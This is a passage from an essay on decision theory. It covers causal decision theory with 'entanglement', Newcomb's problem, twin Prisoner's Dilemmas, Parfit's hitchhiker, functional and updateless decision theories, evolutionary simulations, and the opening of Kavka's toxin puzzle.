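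The words "for every possible set of beliefs" exclude many coincidences. For example, one program might always cooperate, while another cooperates only with opponents it believes to be copies of itself. If the second mistakes the first for a copy, both cooperate. They are not entangled, because the second would defect if it believed its opponent would cooperate regardless. But the definition still requires only matching outputs, not dependence. Two CDT agents written by different people count as weakly entangled over the Prisoner's Dilemma, since each defects whatever it believes about the other. It seems odd to say that the same procedure determines both choices.

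Both kinds of entanglement are equivalence relations, which have three properties. Every decision is entangled with itself, because A(*b*, *d*) always equals A(*b*, *d*) (reflexivity). If one decision is entangled with another, the other is entangled with it, because an equation holds in either direction (symmetry). And if A₁ matches A₂ and A₂ matches A₃ under every set of beliefs, then A₁ matches A₃ under every set of beliefs (transitivity).

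Any relation with these properties sorts things into classes that don't overlap. Yudkowsky's theory required groups of nodes that result from the same calculation, and the proposed classes are meant to be those groups. For example, if a graph contains a player, the predictor's model of the player, and two calculators working on the same sum, the player and the model form one class and the calculators form another. Without transitivity, the player could match the model and the model could match a distant copy without the player matching the copy, so it would be unclear which nodes to group together. The test doesn't require deciding first which nodes are agents, because every logical node can be written as a function from its inputs to its output.

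### CDT with entanglement, step by step

The proposal calls the resulting theory causal decision theory with entanglement, or CDT+E. An agent that follows it does four things:

1. It takes a causal graph that already contains logical nodes and finds the node for its own decision.
2. It compares this node with every other logical node and tries to prove that the two are entangled.
3. It forms a set *E* from its own node and all the nodes for which it has found a proof.
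4. For each option, it sets every node in *E* to that option, traces the causal effects in the usual way, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

In the notation used for the other theories:

CDT+E value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(every node in *E* = *a*)) × U(*o*)

The agent looks for proofs by comparing the two programs' syntax trees, which are diagrams of how each program is built from its parts. If renaming the variables makes the trees identical, the programs must give the same output for every input. Simulating its copy would never finish, because the simulated copy would have to simulate the agent, and so on.

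In Newcomb's problem, the graph contains a node for the agent's decision and one for the predictor's model of it. If the two nodes have the same code, the agent proves that they are entangled and sets both together. If the model's output decides what goes into the box 99% of the time, each option has the same value as in TDT, and the agent takes one box. This requires the graph to represent the model as a program. If the graph contains only "a forecast that is right 99% of the time", the agent has no code to compare with its own. *E* then contains only the agent's own node, so the theory reduces to CDT and the agent takes both boxes.

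The Newcomb result also shows how far back a decision can have effects. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* argues that an agent can affect whatever comes after any place where its decision algorithm runs, but nothing before the earliest such place. The algorithm is much smaller than the whole agent with its memories, so it may run in more places, including in a predictor that knows little else about the agent.

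Against an exact copy, the agent proves that the two decisions are entangled, compares 2 points for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates, as a TDT agent would. The next table shows what happens against other opponents. The first three also run CDT+E and apply the same test for entanglement.

| Opponent | Weakly entangled? | Strongly entangled? | Result with the weak test | Result with the strong test |
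|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | 2 each | 2 each |
| Same code for this game, different taste in chocolate | Yes | No | 2 each | 1 each |
| Same behaviour in every case, differently written code | Yes, but no proof | Yes, but no proof | 1 each | 1 each |
| Program that always cooperates | No | No | 3 for CDT+E, 0 for the opponent | 3 for CDT+E, 0 for the opponent |

The chocolate case counts against using the strong definition everywhere, because two agents lose a point each over a difference that has nothing to do with the game. The agents in the third row are entangled under the definition, but neither can prove it, so both defect. The proposal suggests that a better agent would demand a proof either that it is entangled with its opponent or that it is not. This would require the law of the excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. The constructive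 logic of provers such as Coq normally does without this law. Adding it would let the agent assert that one of the two must hold, but would not establish which.

### What the test cannot establish

No better method of proof could remove this gap entirely. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and it follows that none can tell whether two arbitrary agents are entangled. Two agents can be built from any program M. The first always cooperates. The second reads a number *n* from its beliefs, runs M for *n* steps, defects if M has stopped by then, and otherwise cooperates. The two agents act alike under every set of beliefs exactly when M never stops. A method that could always decide whether such agents were entangled could therefore always decide whether M stops, which is impossible.

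The proposal doesn't claim to have such a method and warns that finding proofs may take a great deal of computing power. But comparing syntax trees is a weak way to search, since it fails even when two programs differ only in that one computes *x* + *y* and the other *y* + *x*. A stronger prover would recognise these as equal but still miss other equivalent programs. Whenever the agent can't match an opponent to itself, it treats the opponent as independent and defects. CDT+E is therefore safe against opponents it can't match, but it will rarely cooperate with anything except a near-duplicate.

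Another problem for the CDT+E formula is that even agents known to be copies can have different beliefs. Suppose one copy's room has a red lamp and the other's has a green one, and both know this. Each chooses left or right. They get 10 points each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. The formula sets both nodes to left or both to right, so it assigns each option a value of 0. The policy "left if red, right if green" would earn each of them 10.

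By the weak definition these copies are entangled, since each would have done what the other does if it had seen the other lamp. What they share is a policy, not an act. The formula should therefore assign a policy π to the whole class and let each member apply it to its own beliefs:

CDT+E value of π = Σ P(*o* | do(each node *i* in *E* = π(*b*ᵢ))) × U(*o*)

The proposal's wording allows for this. Members of the class act together "subject to our respective belief structures", and in one example they settle on a combination of different outputs. But the proposal does not say whose probabilities to use to weigh the outcomes. The copies with the lamps agree about everything that matters, but if one had learned something relevant that the other had not, they could rank the same policies differently, and the class would have no single best policy. Both could go back to the beliefs they held before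 either learned anything, but that means choosing a vantage point, which the definition had seemed to avoid.

The test also sorts only the nodes that are already in the graph. The proposal states that, like TDT, it has no procedure for adding them, and a commenter asks where its logical nodes come from. Another commenter suggests that an agent might learn the connection. If several copies of a learning program each control a robot arm, and each sees all the arms move in unison, each will conclude that it controls every arm and would need extra data to treat the arms as independent. This is plausible when the agent can observe the results many times, but in a single game it sees the copy's move only after making its own.

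### Changing the graph and keeping CDT

Some readers of the proposal thought CDT needed no new relation between decisions. In their view, ordinary CDT gives the right answer once the agent's picture of the world correctly includes the link between the forecast and the choice. One pointed out that a graph with separate arrows from the act and the forecast to the money makes the act and the forecast independent, which contradicts the story. He would draw an arrow from the act to the forecast, and CDT then one-boxes. Others replied that CDT's usual graph does include a common cause of the act and the forecast, that intervening on the act cuts its link to that cause, and that arrows should follow the order of time. Drawing arrows from acts to forecasts would also produce a loop if two predictors forecast each other.

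If we draw an arrow from the first copy's act to the second's because the two always match, we must also draw one from the second's to the first's for the same reason. The two arrows form a loop, which a causal graph can't contain. So if both copies use the same graph, at least one of them has no influence on the other and should defect according to CDT.

One participant suggested a new kind of arrow that represents correlation and carries information about the agent's decision. A reader who works on causal graphs answered that these graphs already have a two-headed arrow for a hidden common cause. But an intervention on an act cuts this arrow too, so the CDT agent would still defect. If the agent keeps the arrow intact, it has to explain why it doesn't do the same in the smoking lesion problem. Deciding which correlations to keep is difficult. CDT+E keeps those that arise because the same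 procedure determines both things.

In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, Poellinger (2013) replies to Spohn with "causal knowledge patterns", which are ordinary causal graphs with non-causal knowledge added in the form of what he calls epistemic contours. A player can then know that the choice and the prediction are linked without believing that one causes the other. Poellinger arrives at one-boxing and considers this route more intuitive than Spohn's and closer to Nozick's story.

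A non-causal link can change the choice only if it survives the intervention that cuts the causal arrows. Because it isn't causal, it also doesn't need to point one way, so it would suit a pair of copies better than an arrow from the act to the forecast would. We still need a reason to give the forecast such a link but not the lesion. Poellinger's closeness to the story helps here, since a prediction is about the choice in a way that a lesion is not.

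*postCDT*, a short LessWrong post, connects the copies through a common effect, so neither copy has to be upstream of the other. Suppose two people toss separate coins and we keep only the tosses on which the coins match. Among those tosses, each coin is perfect evidence about the other, though neither influences the other. The post adds a node that is 1 if both copies make the same choice and 0 otherwise, and fixes it at 1. The agent cuts the arrows into its own act, as in CDT, but keeps this node at 1 when it compares its options. Setting its own act to "cooperate" then implies that the copy cooperates, and setting it to "defect" implies that the copy defects. The agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so it cooperates.

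The agent cuts only the arrows into its own act, not those into the copy's. *postCDT* notes that this leads to odd behaviour in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose the agent has a twin who shares its lesion status and always makes the same choice. If the agent smokes, so does the twin. Because the arrow from the lesion to the twin's act is still in place, the twin's smoking is evidence of the lesion. The agent therefore assigns smoking and abstaining the same values as EDT does. So it smokes if it is alone and abstains if it has a twin, although the twin has no effect on anyone's health.

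The post describes the theory as probably an unmotivated modification of EDT, and a later edit concedes that the literal version fails unless the agent's own decision is deterministic. A commenter finds the extra node more natural. He takes it to represent a logical fact, and fixing its value just requires the same computation to give the same result everywhere. He also finds that the theory falls short when the agent sees the result of a forecast before acting, and suggests that the agent should then choose a table of responses to possible inputs. This is again a choice of policy, though only over a limited set of observations.

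An agent could also keep using CDT but change its beliefs about where it is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the idea that a player in Newcomb's problem might be a simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast. A simulated player's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose the player has credence *c* that it is a simulation and cares about the real player's winnings. One-boxing then gains *c* × $1,000,000 and costs (1 − *c*) × $1,000, so CDT recommends it once *c* is above about 0.1%.

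Cooper and colleagues look for reasonable beliefs of this kind under which causal decision theory (CDT) would recommend the best ex ante policy in such problems generally. The simple argument from simulation does not work for copies who care only about their own scores. Neither run affects the other, so a player gains no influence by being unsure which run it is.

### Bets on entangled particles

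Some philosophers have argued that actual quantum entanglement counts against CDT. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell’s theorem*, starts from a standard formula for the probabilities that a causal decision theorist should use:

Causal probability of *o* given *a* = Σ P(*K*) × P(*o* | *a*, *K*)

Each *K* is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. If an act can't influence an outcome, then given *K* the act makes no difference to it. So if two detectors can't influence each other, each detector's output depends only on *K* and that detector's own setting. This is mathematically the same as assuming that each pair of particles carries a common list of answers.

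An agent whose probabilities have this form, and who expects matching outputs on matching settings, must expect a match at least a third of the time when the settings differ. Suppose a $0.70 ticket pays $1 if the outputs differ on a randomly chosen pair of different settings. The agent will value the ticket at no more than $0.67 and refuse it, however many runs of the experiment it has watched, although the ticket is really worth $0.75. Cavalcanti concludes that either CDT is wrong or it makes rational betting depend on which causal account of quantum mechanics one accepts. Arif Ahmed and Adam Caulton used similar bets in 2014 to argue for rejecting CDT.

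Koberinski and colleagues reply that CDT doesn't depend on a deep metaphysical notion of causation. It requires agents to use the chances of outcomes given their acts, which experiments have established. A causal decision theorist who thinks a law of nature correlates the particles without any causal link between them can use that law and buy the ticket. They also argue that Ahmed and Caulton's assumptions contradict the interpretations they are meant to test. For example, on one interpretation the two outputs depend on each other non-causally, but Ahmed and Caulton require a causal decision theorist who accepts it to treat the outputs as independent. An evidential decision theorist who treated them as independent would lose the same bets.

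A participant in the discussion of *Another problem with CDT, involving Bell's Theorem* similarly argues that the two particles have one wavefunction, the mathematical object that describes their joint state. On this view, the player who loses money is combining CDT with a misunderstanding of physics.

The reply seems right about the bets, since an agent can choose acts for their effects without ignoring a well-tested law. But it makes CDT somewhat less clear, because the agent now needs to know which non-causal correlations count. Koberinski and colleagues count those that no plausible causal mechanism would explain away. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a personality test determines whether a closed box contains $1,000, and another $50 lies in plain view. They hold that CDT still recommends taking both, because the choice can't affect the test. Two copies of a program are more like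 the personality test than the particles, since their shared code fully explains the correlation. So even if the reply succeeds, it gives a causal decision theorist no reason to cooperate with a copy.

### Agents that are similar but not copies

Exact copies are rare outside computing, and most interest in entangled decisions concerns agents that only reason alike. *Dependency Equilibria*, a paper in game theory, studies players with "entangled belief systems" and says that it intends no allusion to quantum theory. The players may believe that a common cause influences both their acts, without believing that the acts influence each other. The paper considers the objection that choices in a model of a game are interventions from outside and so have no common cause. Spohn and the two-boxers disagree about the same point.

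*Conditions for superrationality-motivated cooperation* concerns players who cooperate because they expect anyone reasoning as they do to reach the same conclusion. In one objection from its discussion, Alice believes that her decision and Bob's are entangled, but Bob cooperates whatever happens. Both cooperate, but Bob would still cooperate if Alice defected, so her belief is false and she scores one point less than she would by defecting. Two players can't make their decisions depend on each other just by believing that they do. The weak definition correctly classifies these decisions as not entangled, provided Alice would defect under some other beliefs, which she presumably would.

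For players who can't read each other's code, the useful question is how probable entanglement has to be. The LessWrong proposal suggests adding such probabilities to the graph as future work, and the calculation is short. Let *e* be the probability that the other player's decision is entangled with one's own, and suppose that otherwise the other player cooperates with some fixed probability *r*:

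Cooperating: 2*e* + (1 − *e*) × 2*r*

Defecting: *e* + (1 − *e*) × (1 + 2*r*)

The difference is 2*e* − 1, so cooperating is better if entanglement is more likely than not, whatever the value of *r*. In Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning favours one-boxing once *e* is above 0.1%, because the possible gain is a thousand times the cost. A person could therefore doubt that any predictor runs their decision procedure and still take one box, but defect against a stranger who seems to think much as they do.

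*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues that such conditions hold less often than people who have thought about the idea tend to assume, and that decision-entanglement is more complex and fragile. ECL, or evidential cooperation in large worlds, is the idea that one should promote the values of distant agents whose decisions correlate with one's own, since they will then probably do the same. "Cause prio" is the ranking of charitable causes by importance. According to the post, the agents entangled with a given person will either have roughly the same values, which leaves little to trade, or have values the person can hardly predict, in which case trade is impossible or would take a lot of resources. To benefit, the person would have to know what those values are, how common each is among the entangled agents, and which acts would serve them.

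## Parfit's hitchhiker: paying after the rescue

In Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor or the copy has done. Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, removes that uncertainty. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a traveller dying in the desert. A driver stops and offers a lift to the city if the traveller will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine once they arrive. She can't enforce this, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone who promises to pay will do it. For the traveller, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. The traveller promises, the driver believes it, and they are now in the city. Should the traveller pay?

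Suppose the traveller cares only about these sums and will never meet the driver again. Paying after the rescue costs $1,000 and achieves nothing, so CDT recommends refusing. EDT also recommends refusing, although it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Taking one box is evidence that the closed box contains money, but the traveller already knows that the driver gave them a lift, so paying would only make them $1,000 poorer.

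A traveller who follows either theory can work this out in the desert, and so can't honestly promise to pay. The driver usually notices and drives on. Judged before the driver has made up her mind, the two policies have these expected values:

Paying: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990

Refusing: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

From that vantage point, the two-step rule requires the traveller to pay. Paying is the better policy if the driver's predictions are more than about 50.03% accurate. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses a driver who is right only 70% of the time, which makes paying worth −$300,700 and refusing −$700,000.

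### The same case with transparent boxes

In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. Box A contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects the player to leave box A behind after seeing both boxes full. The player sees two full boxes and has to decide whether to take the extra $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as the hitchhiker's. The payoffs confirm it, provided a player who finds box B empty takes the $1,000:

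| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable forecast, agent gives up $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Favourable forecast, agent keeps $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Unfavourable forecast | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Every amount in the right-hand column is $1,001,000 higher than the one beside it. Adding the same sum to every outcome can't change which choice is best, so anyone who cares only about the payoffs should treat the two cases alike.

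Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the desert story makes death vivid while the box story makes the extra $1,000 vivid, or that refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that we shouldn't trust intuitions much when they depend so heavily on how the story is told. That seems right if vividness explains the difference, but less so if betrayal does, because the traveller made a promise, and most people regard a promise as a reason to pay whatever decision theory says. The player with the boxes promised nothing, so that case better tests whether a commitment nobody made can give an agent a reason to act.

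The predictor has to forecast what the player would do on seeing a particular observation. If she instead filled box B whenever she expected the player to one-box, whatever the player saw, a player could falsify every forecast by taking one box if B is empty and both if it is full. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that the predictor then cannot be as accurate as the problem supposes. They recommend treating forecasts as depending on the agent's rule for responding to observations, and not on the act itself. The driver's forecast already has this form, because she asks what the traveller would do in the city.

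### How functional decision theory reaches its answer

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, whose inputs are the agent's beliefs and observations. The agent asks which output would have the best results, counting its effects wherever something computes or models the function. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the function and whatever computes it "subjunctive dependence". The answers of two calculators working on the same sum depend on the same function in this way, but their colors don't, even if both are pink, since painting one green would leave the other pink.

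In its graphical form, FDT differs from CDT in two ways. An FDT agent intervenes on a node for the output of its decision function, as a TDT agent does. It also handles observations differently. A CDT agent that sees a full box discards every possibility in which the box is empty. An FDT agent uses what it sees only to pick out the node on which to intervene. If *F*(*x*) is the output of its decision function when it observes *x*, then:

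FDT value of *a* after observing *x* = Σ P(*o* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*)) × U(*o*)

The graph for the transparent boxes has one node for *F*(full) and another for *F*(empty). The forecast depends on *F*(full) and determines what the player sees, and therefore which of the two nodes controls the player's act. A player who sees a full box compares two settings of *F*(full):

1. If the output is "one-box", the predictor foresees this 99% of the time and the player gets $1,000,000. In the other 1% of cases, box B is empty and the player takes $1,000. The expected value is $990,010.
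2. If the output is "two-box", the predictor wrongly fills the box 1% of the time and the player gets $1,001,000. In the other 99% of cases, the player gets $1,000. The expected value is $11,000.

So the FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind. Oddly, when it evaluates two-boxing, box B is empty in nearly all the cases it considers, although the agent is looking at a full one. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the predictor has modelled the agent's reasoning about what to do on seeing a full box. If that reasoning ended in "take both", the predictor would probably have left the box empty, and the agent would never have physically carried out the conclusion.

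This requires the agent to suppose that its decision function has an output it doesn't have, a difficulty TDT already faced. The agent might try to avoid it by asking which other decision function it would be best to have and copying that one. Yudkowsky and Soares find that this doesn't help. The predictor forecasts the function the agent really uses, so the agent would still have to suppose that this function behaves like the better one.

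### From precommitting to acting as though one had

Yudkowsky and Soares also give an argument for one-boxing that doesn't use their graphs. Agents that follow CDT or EDT would precommit to one-boxing if they had advance notice of the transparent boxes. If it is rational to precommit to something, they argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted to it.

The appeal to precommitment doesn't justify acting on every correlation between an act and a good outcome. Suppose a CDT agent can make two binding commitments, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and one not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. It can make the first before the predictor's forecast and the second before the cancer spreads. It will commit to one-boxing but not to avoiding smoking, because giving up smoking wouldn't improve its chance of survival. Asking what an agent would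 have committed to thus distinguishes the two problems, and a causal decision theorist can agree with both answers.

The argument shows that it is good to be someone who will predictably pay. But a commitment to pay, like the pill in Newcomb's problem, helps only if the agent makes it before the forecast, and a traveller already in the city is too late. Schwarz would deny, as he does for Newcomb's problem, that the benefit of being such a person makes the act of paying rational. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal decision theorists Burgess and Joyce also accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time.

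Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the correct theory should endorse its own use, the reflective consistency that Yudkowsky wanted from TDT. The two sides disagree partly about what "rational" should apply to. A traveller could pay out of loyalty to their past self, as *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes, and still agree with Burgess and Joyce about the theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the argument from precommitment is persuasive because FDT agents do better. This repeats the dispute over wealth, except that EDT agents now do worse too. Causal decision theorists compare only the travellers who reached the city, while Yudkowsky and Soares also count those who died in the desert.

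### Commitment devices and blindfolds

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents have no need for binding commitments. Topper calls this "costless commitment". An FDT agent in the desert will hand over the money later without a device that forces it to. A CDT agent would pay up to $979,010 for such a device, because that is the difference in expected value between paying and not paying after the rescue.

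But a device can both make an agent pay and show the driver that the agent will pay. An FDT agent needs no help to pay, but it still loses when the driver misreads it. A bond that the driver could check would guarantee the lift and raise the expected value from −$10,990 to −$1,000, so even an FDT agent should be willing to spend up to $9,990 on one. With Topper's less perceptive driver, the bond would be worth $299,700. It would be worthless to an FDT agent only if the driver were a perfect predictor. Topper allows for this when he says that costless commitment works better the more accurately others can predict the agent.

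An EDT agent facing the transparent boxes also violates economists' usual assumption that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. If it looks, it will take both boxes, as the predictor foresaw, and it can expect $11,000. If it wears a blindfold and the predictor allowed for that, it will take one box and can expect $990,000. It should therefore pay up to $979,000 not to see. A CDT agent has no use for the blindfold, because it takes both boxes either way.

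An FDT agent would rather look. It can always ignore what it sees, so looking leaves it at least as well off as wearing a blindfold would. It does $10 better on average, because it can take the $1,000 in the 1% of cases where box B is empty. This reasoning assumes that the predictor responds only to what the agent would do. If the driver refused to pick up anyone who had looked at a map, even an FDT agent could have a good reason not to look at one. So Yudkowsky and Soares's claim holds for information that nobody else penalises the agent for having.

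### Why entanglement is not enough

The LessWrong proposal about entangled decisions claims that CDT+E solves Parfit's hitchhiker trivially. It is easy to see why. The driver models the traveller's decision, so the traveller can prove that the two are entangled and set both to "pay", which leads to a lift. But this calculation belongs in the desert. The traveller has to hand over the money in the city, and an ordinary causal decision theorist updates on everything observed by then. If CDT+E does the same, its formula becomes:

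CDT+E value of *a* in the city = Σ P(*o* | do(every node in *E* = *a*), in the city) × U(*o*)

Setting every node to "pay" gives −$1,000. Setting every node to "refuse" would normally mean a 99% chance of dying in the desert, but the traveller knows they didn't die. That leaves only the case in which the driver made a mistake, where refusing is worth $0, so the traveller refuses and keeps the money.

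A more accurate driver doesn't change this. If she errs once in a billion trips, the traveller who considers refusing only has to suppose that she erred on this one. If she never errs, it is impossible to refuse and be in the city, so the formula leaves the value of refusing undefined. An agent that ignored options with undefined values would pay. But a theory on which one should pay a perfect driver and cheat a nearly perfect one has hardly solved the problem.

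CDT+E can recommend paying, as intended, if the traveller chooses a policy for all the entangled decisions and weights the outcomes by the beliefs held in the desert. Paying is then worth −$10,990 and refusing −$990,000. This result depends on using the earlier beliefs, which the definition of entanglement doesn't require.

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs to show what is missing. In these graphs, each ordinary node, such as the forecast or the act, has a second node for the mechanism that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism for the act is the agent's decision rule, such as "take one box if B is full and both if it is empty". In the transparent case, arrows run from the decision rule to the act and to the mechanism behind the forecast. Another arrow runs from the forecast to the act, because the agent sees the result of the forecast before choosing.

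They argue that an agent needs two changes to act as it would have committed itself to act. It has to choose its decision rule instead of its act, and it has to stop conditioning on what it has observed. The payoffs show that neither change is enough without the other. In this table, *p* is the agent's probability that box B is full before it looks, and each cell gives the value of one-boxing and then of two-boxing:

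| | Conditions on seeing B full | Does not condition on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an act | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 × *p* or $1,000 more |
| Chooses a decision rule | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | $990,010 or $11,000 |

An agent that chooses an act cuts the arrow from its decision rule to that act, so its choice has no connection with the forecast. An agent that chooses a rule but conditions on the full box keeps the connection, but it has already fixed the box's contents, which are the only thing the rule could have influenced through the forecast. One-boxing comes out ahead only in the bottom right-hand cell, where the agent chooses a rule without conditioning on the full box.

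MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if it makes both changes, and "updateful" if it doesn't. They distinguish this from the question of whether the agent calculates with evidence, with physical causes, or with causes that include logical nodes. The combinations give six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
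| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

CDT+E, if it updates in the usual way, behaves like updateful FDT. Updateless CDT does the opposite in the last two columns. It takes only one of the transparent boxes, and needs no logical nodes to do so, because its decision rule is an ordinary physical cause of the forecast. But it defects against a twin, because changing one copy's rule has no physical effect on the other's. Entanglement therefore solves the twins' problem, and updatelessness solves the hitchhiker's. The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies can't show whether a theory is updateless, because neither player observes anything before choosing.

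The two ingredients also differ in how an agent could learn what it needs to know. One could in principle test decision rules for the hitchhiker by assigning people at random to be trained to pay or to refuse, sending them all into the desert, and counting how many from each group come back. Nobody has described a comparable experiment for logical causes, and MacDermott and colleagues say we don't know how an FDT agent could acquire its graph even in principle. They suggest that updateless EDT, which needs only correlations, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

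The table doesn't show that a traveller ought to be updateless. Someone standing in the city has excellent evidence of being there, and a causal decision theorist finds it unreasonable to ignore that evidence when choosing. The central principle of updateless decision theory (UDT) is to choose without updating on such evidence.

### Payers and refusers in an evolving population

Topper tried to settle the matter with a simulation. He created 3,000 agents, half following FDT and half following CDT, and had each play the transparent game against a predictor with 99% accuracy. Box A held 1,000 units and box B held either 10,000 or nothing. In each generation the agents played 100 rounds. He then copied 1% of them, weighted towards those with high winnings, removed 1%, weighted towards those with low winnings, and reassigned 0.1% to a random type.

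An FDT agent in this game can expect 9,910 units a round and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT spread so quickly that even a population that started with only CDT agents reached the same end state within 200 generations, once random reassignment introduced a few FDT agents.

Topper then ran the game six times with random rewards and a random accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT agents quickly took over in three of these runs, and the lowest accuracy among the three was 68.9%. FDT recommends one-boxing only when it is the better policy, which requires the smaller reward to be less than (2*p* − 1)/*p* times the larger one, where *p* is the predictor's accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the smaller reward has to be less than two thirds of the larger. Otherwise FDT agents take both boxes as CDT agents do, and neither type has an advantage.

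He also simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players get 7 each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. The population began with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and agents that always cooperate. Each player received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, they could expect 6.8 points a game, compared with 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. When the signals were at most 60% accurate, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to win in the long run when accuracy reached about 65%.

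These results show how little accuracy a predictor needs for a disposition to pay to be profitable. They don't settle the philosophical dispute, because causal decision theorists already agree that payers do better than refusers. Topper fixed how each type would act, and selection then favoured whichever type had earned more.

The simulation is more useful as an explanation of why people feel they should pay. Topper suggests that people's intentions are partly visible in their faces and manner, and that honour and trustworthiness may have evolved because others could detect them. He compares this to a reputation that takes effect immediately: cheating someone ordinarily makes the next person less trusting, but a visible intention to cheat deters the person one is dealing with now. This could explain why honest people pay without calculating, but it gives no new reason to pay to someone who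 has reached the city and has no such feelings.

### Could the traveller still be in the driver's head?

A CDT agent could have a forward-looking reason to pay if it were unsure whether it had really reached the city. It might instead be a simulation in the driver's forecast, as Cooper and colleagues suggest for Newcomb's problem, and its choice would then determine whether the real traveller gets a lift. This agent controls either the forecast or the act and doesn't know which, whereas an FDT agent chooses as if it controlled both.

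Their method applies to the hitchhiker if the driver achieves her 99% accuracy by simulating the traveller 98% of the time and tossing a coin otherwise. Under a rule called generalised thirding, the agent's credence in each situation should be proportional to the number of agents it expects to find there. If the agent expects to pay, the expected numbers are 0.98 simulated travellers and 0.99 real ones in the city, so its credence that it is simulated should be about 49.7%. If it expects to refuse, the expected number of real travellers in the city falls to 0.01, and that credence rises to about 99%. Paying in a simulation gains the real traveller around $1,000,000, while paying in reality costs $1,000. An agent that cares about the real traveller should therefore pay, by CDT's own standard.

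Cooper and colleagues prove a general result about forecasts, each described by a function from the agent's probability of choosing an act to the predictor's probability of responding in a certain way. If this function is a polynomial with no negative coefficients, a finite number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. If it is merely continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. If it is differentiable, meaning it has a well-defined slope everywhere, there are beliefs about one's location under which CDT permits every policy that is best ex ante. They judge policies by EDT, so the best policy is the one it would be the best news to learn one has. An appendix extends the result to agents that might make several different observations, which the transparent boxes require.

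However, CDT permits the best policy but doesn't require it, and may permit others as well. It permits a policy if an agent that expects to follow it would see no gain in departing from it, which depends only on the effects of small changes. In one variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, CDT permits cooperating about 88% of the time, which is the best policy, and also about 36% of the time, which is the worst. An agent that had settled on the worst policy would find no causal reason to change it. FDT and updateless theories avoid this problem because they compare whole policies.

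The result also fails for forecasts that jump. Suppose the driver gives a lift only to travellers whose chance of paying is at least 90%. The chance of a lift then jumps from 0 to 1 when the chance of paying reaches 90%, so the function relating the two has no slope at that point. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problem with a jump, no reasonable beliefs about one's location make CDT permit the best policy. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being somewhere that had no chance of arising. They also assume that when several choices depend on the agent's policy, any randomness in one is independent of the randomness in the others.

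A simpler worry about the hitchhiker case is that a driver who judges people by their faces may not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction anyway if it will match what the agent does, because only the prediction's functional properties matter. That is easier to accept about a predictor who runs the agent's program than about a driver who notices that a stranger won't meet her eye. A traveller who is sure that nothing in the driver's head is deciding whether to pay has no reason under CDT to pay her.

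## The toxin puzzle: whether a past intention gives a present reason

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined an eccentric billionaire who, unlike the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, cares only about what someone intends to do, not what they will do. He offers to pay a player $1,000,000 if, at midnight, they intend to drink a vial of toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would cause a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if the player has it, the money will be in their account by ten the next morning, hours before the time for drinking. The player is then free to change their mind and keep the money.

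Kavka doesn't put a price on the illness. If it is as bad as losing $10,000, the possible results are:

| | Drinks | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to at midnight | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Didn't intend to | −$10,000 | $0 |

By the afternoon the player knows whether the money has arrived, and drinking costs $10,000 either way, so CDT and EDT both recommend not drinking. Earning the million is harder than it looks, even though people form intentions all the time, because someone who plans to collect the money and then change their mind doesn't intend to drink. Kavka points out that such a person at most intends to intend to drink.

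### Why the player can't simply decide

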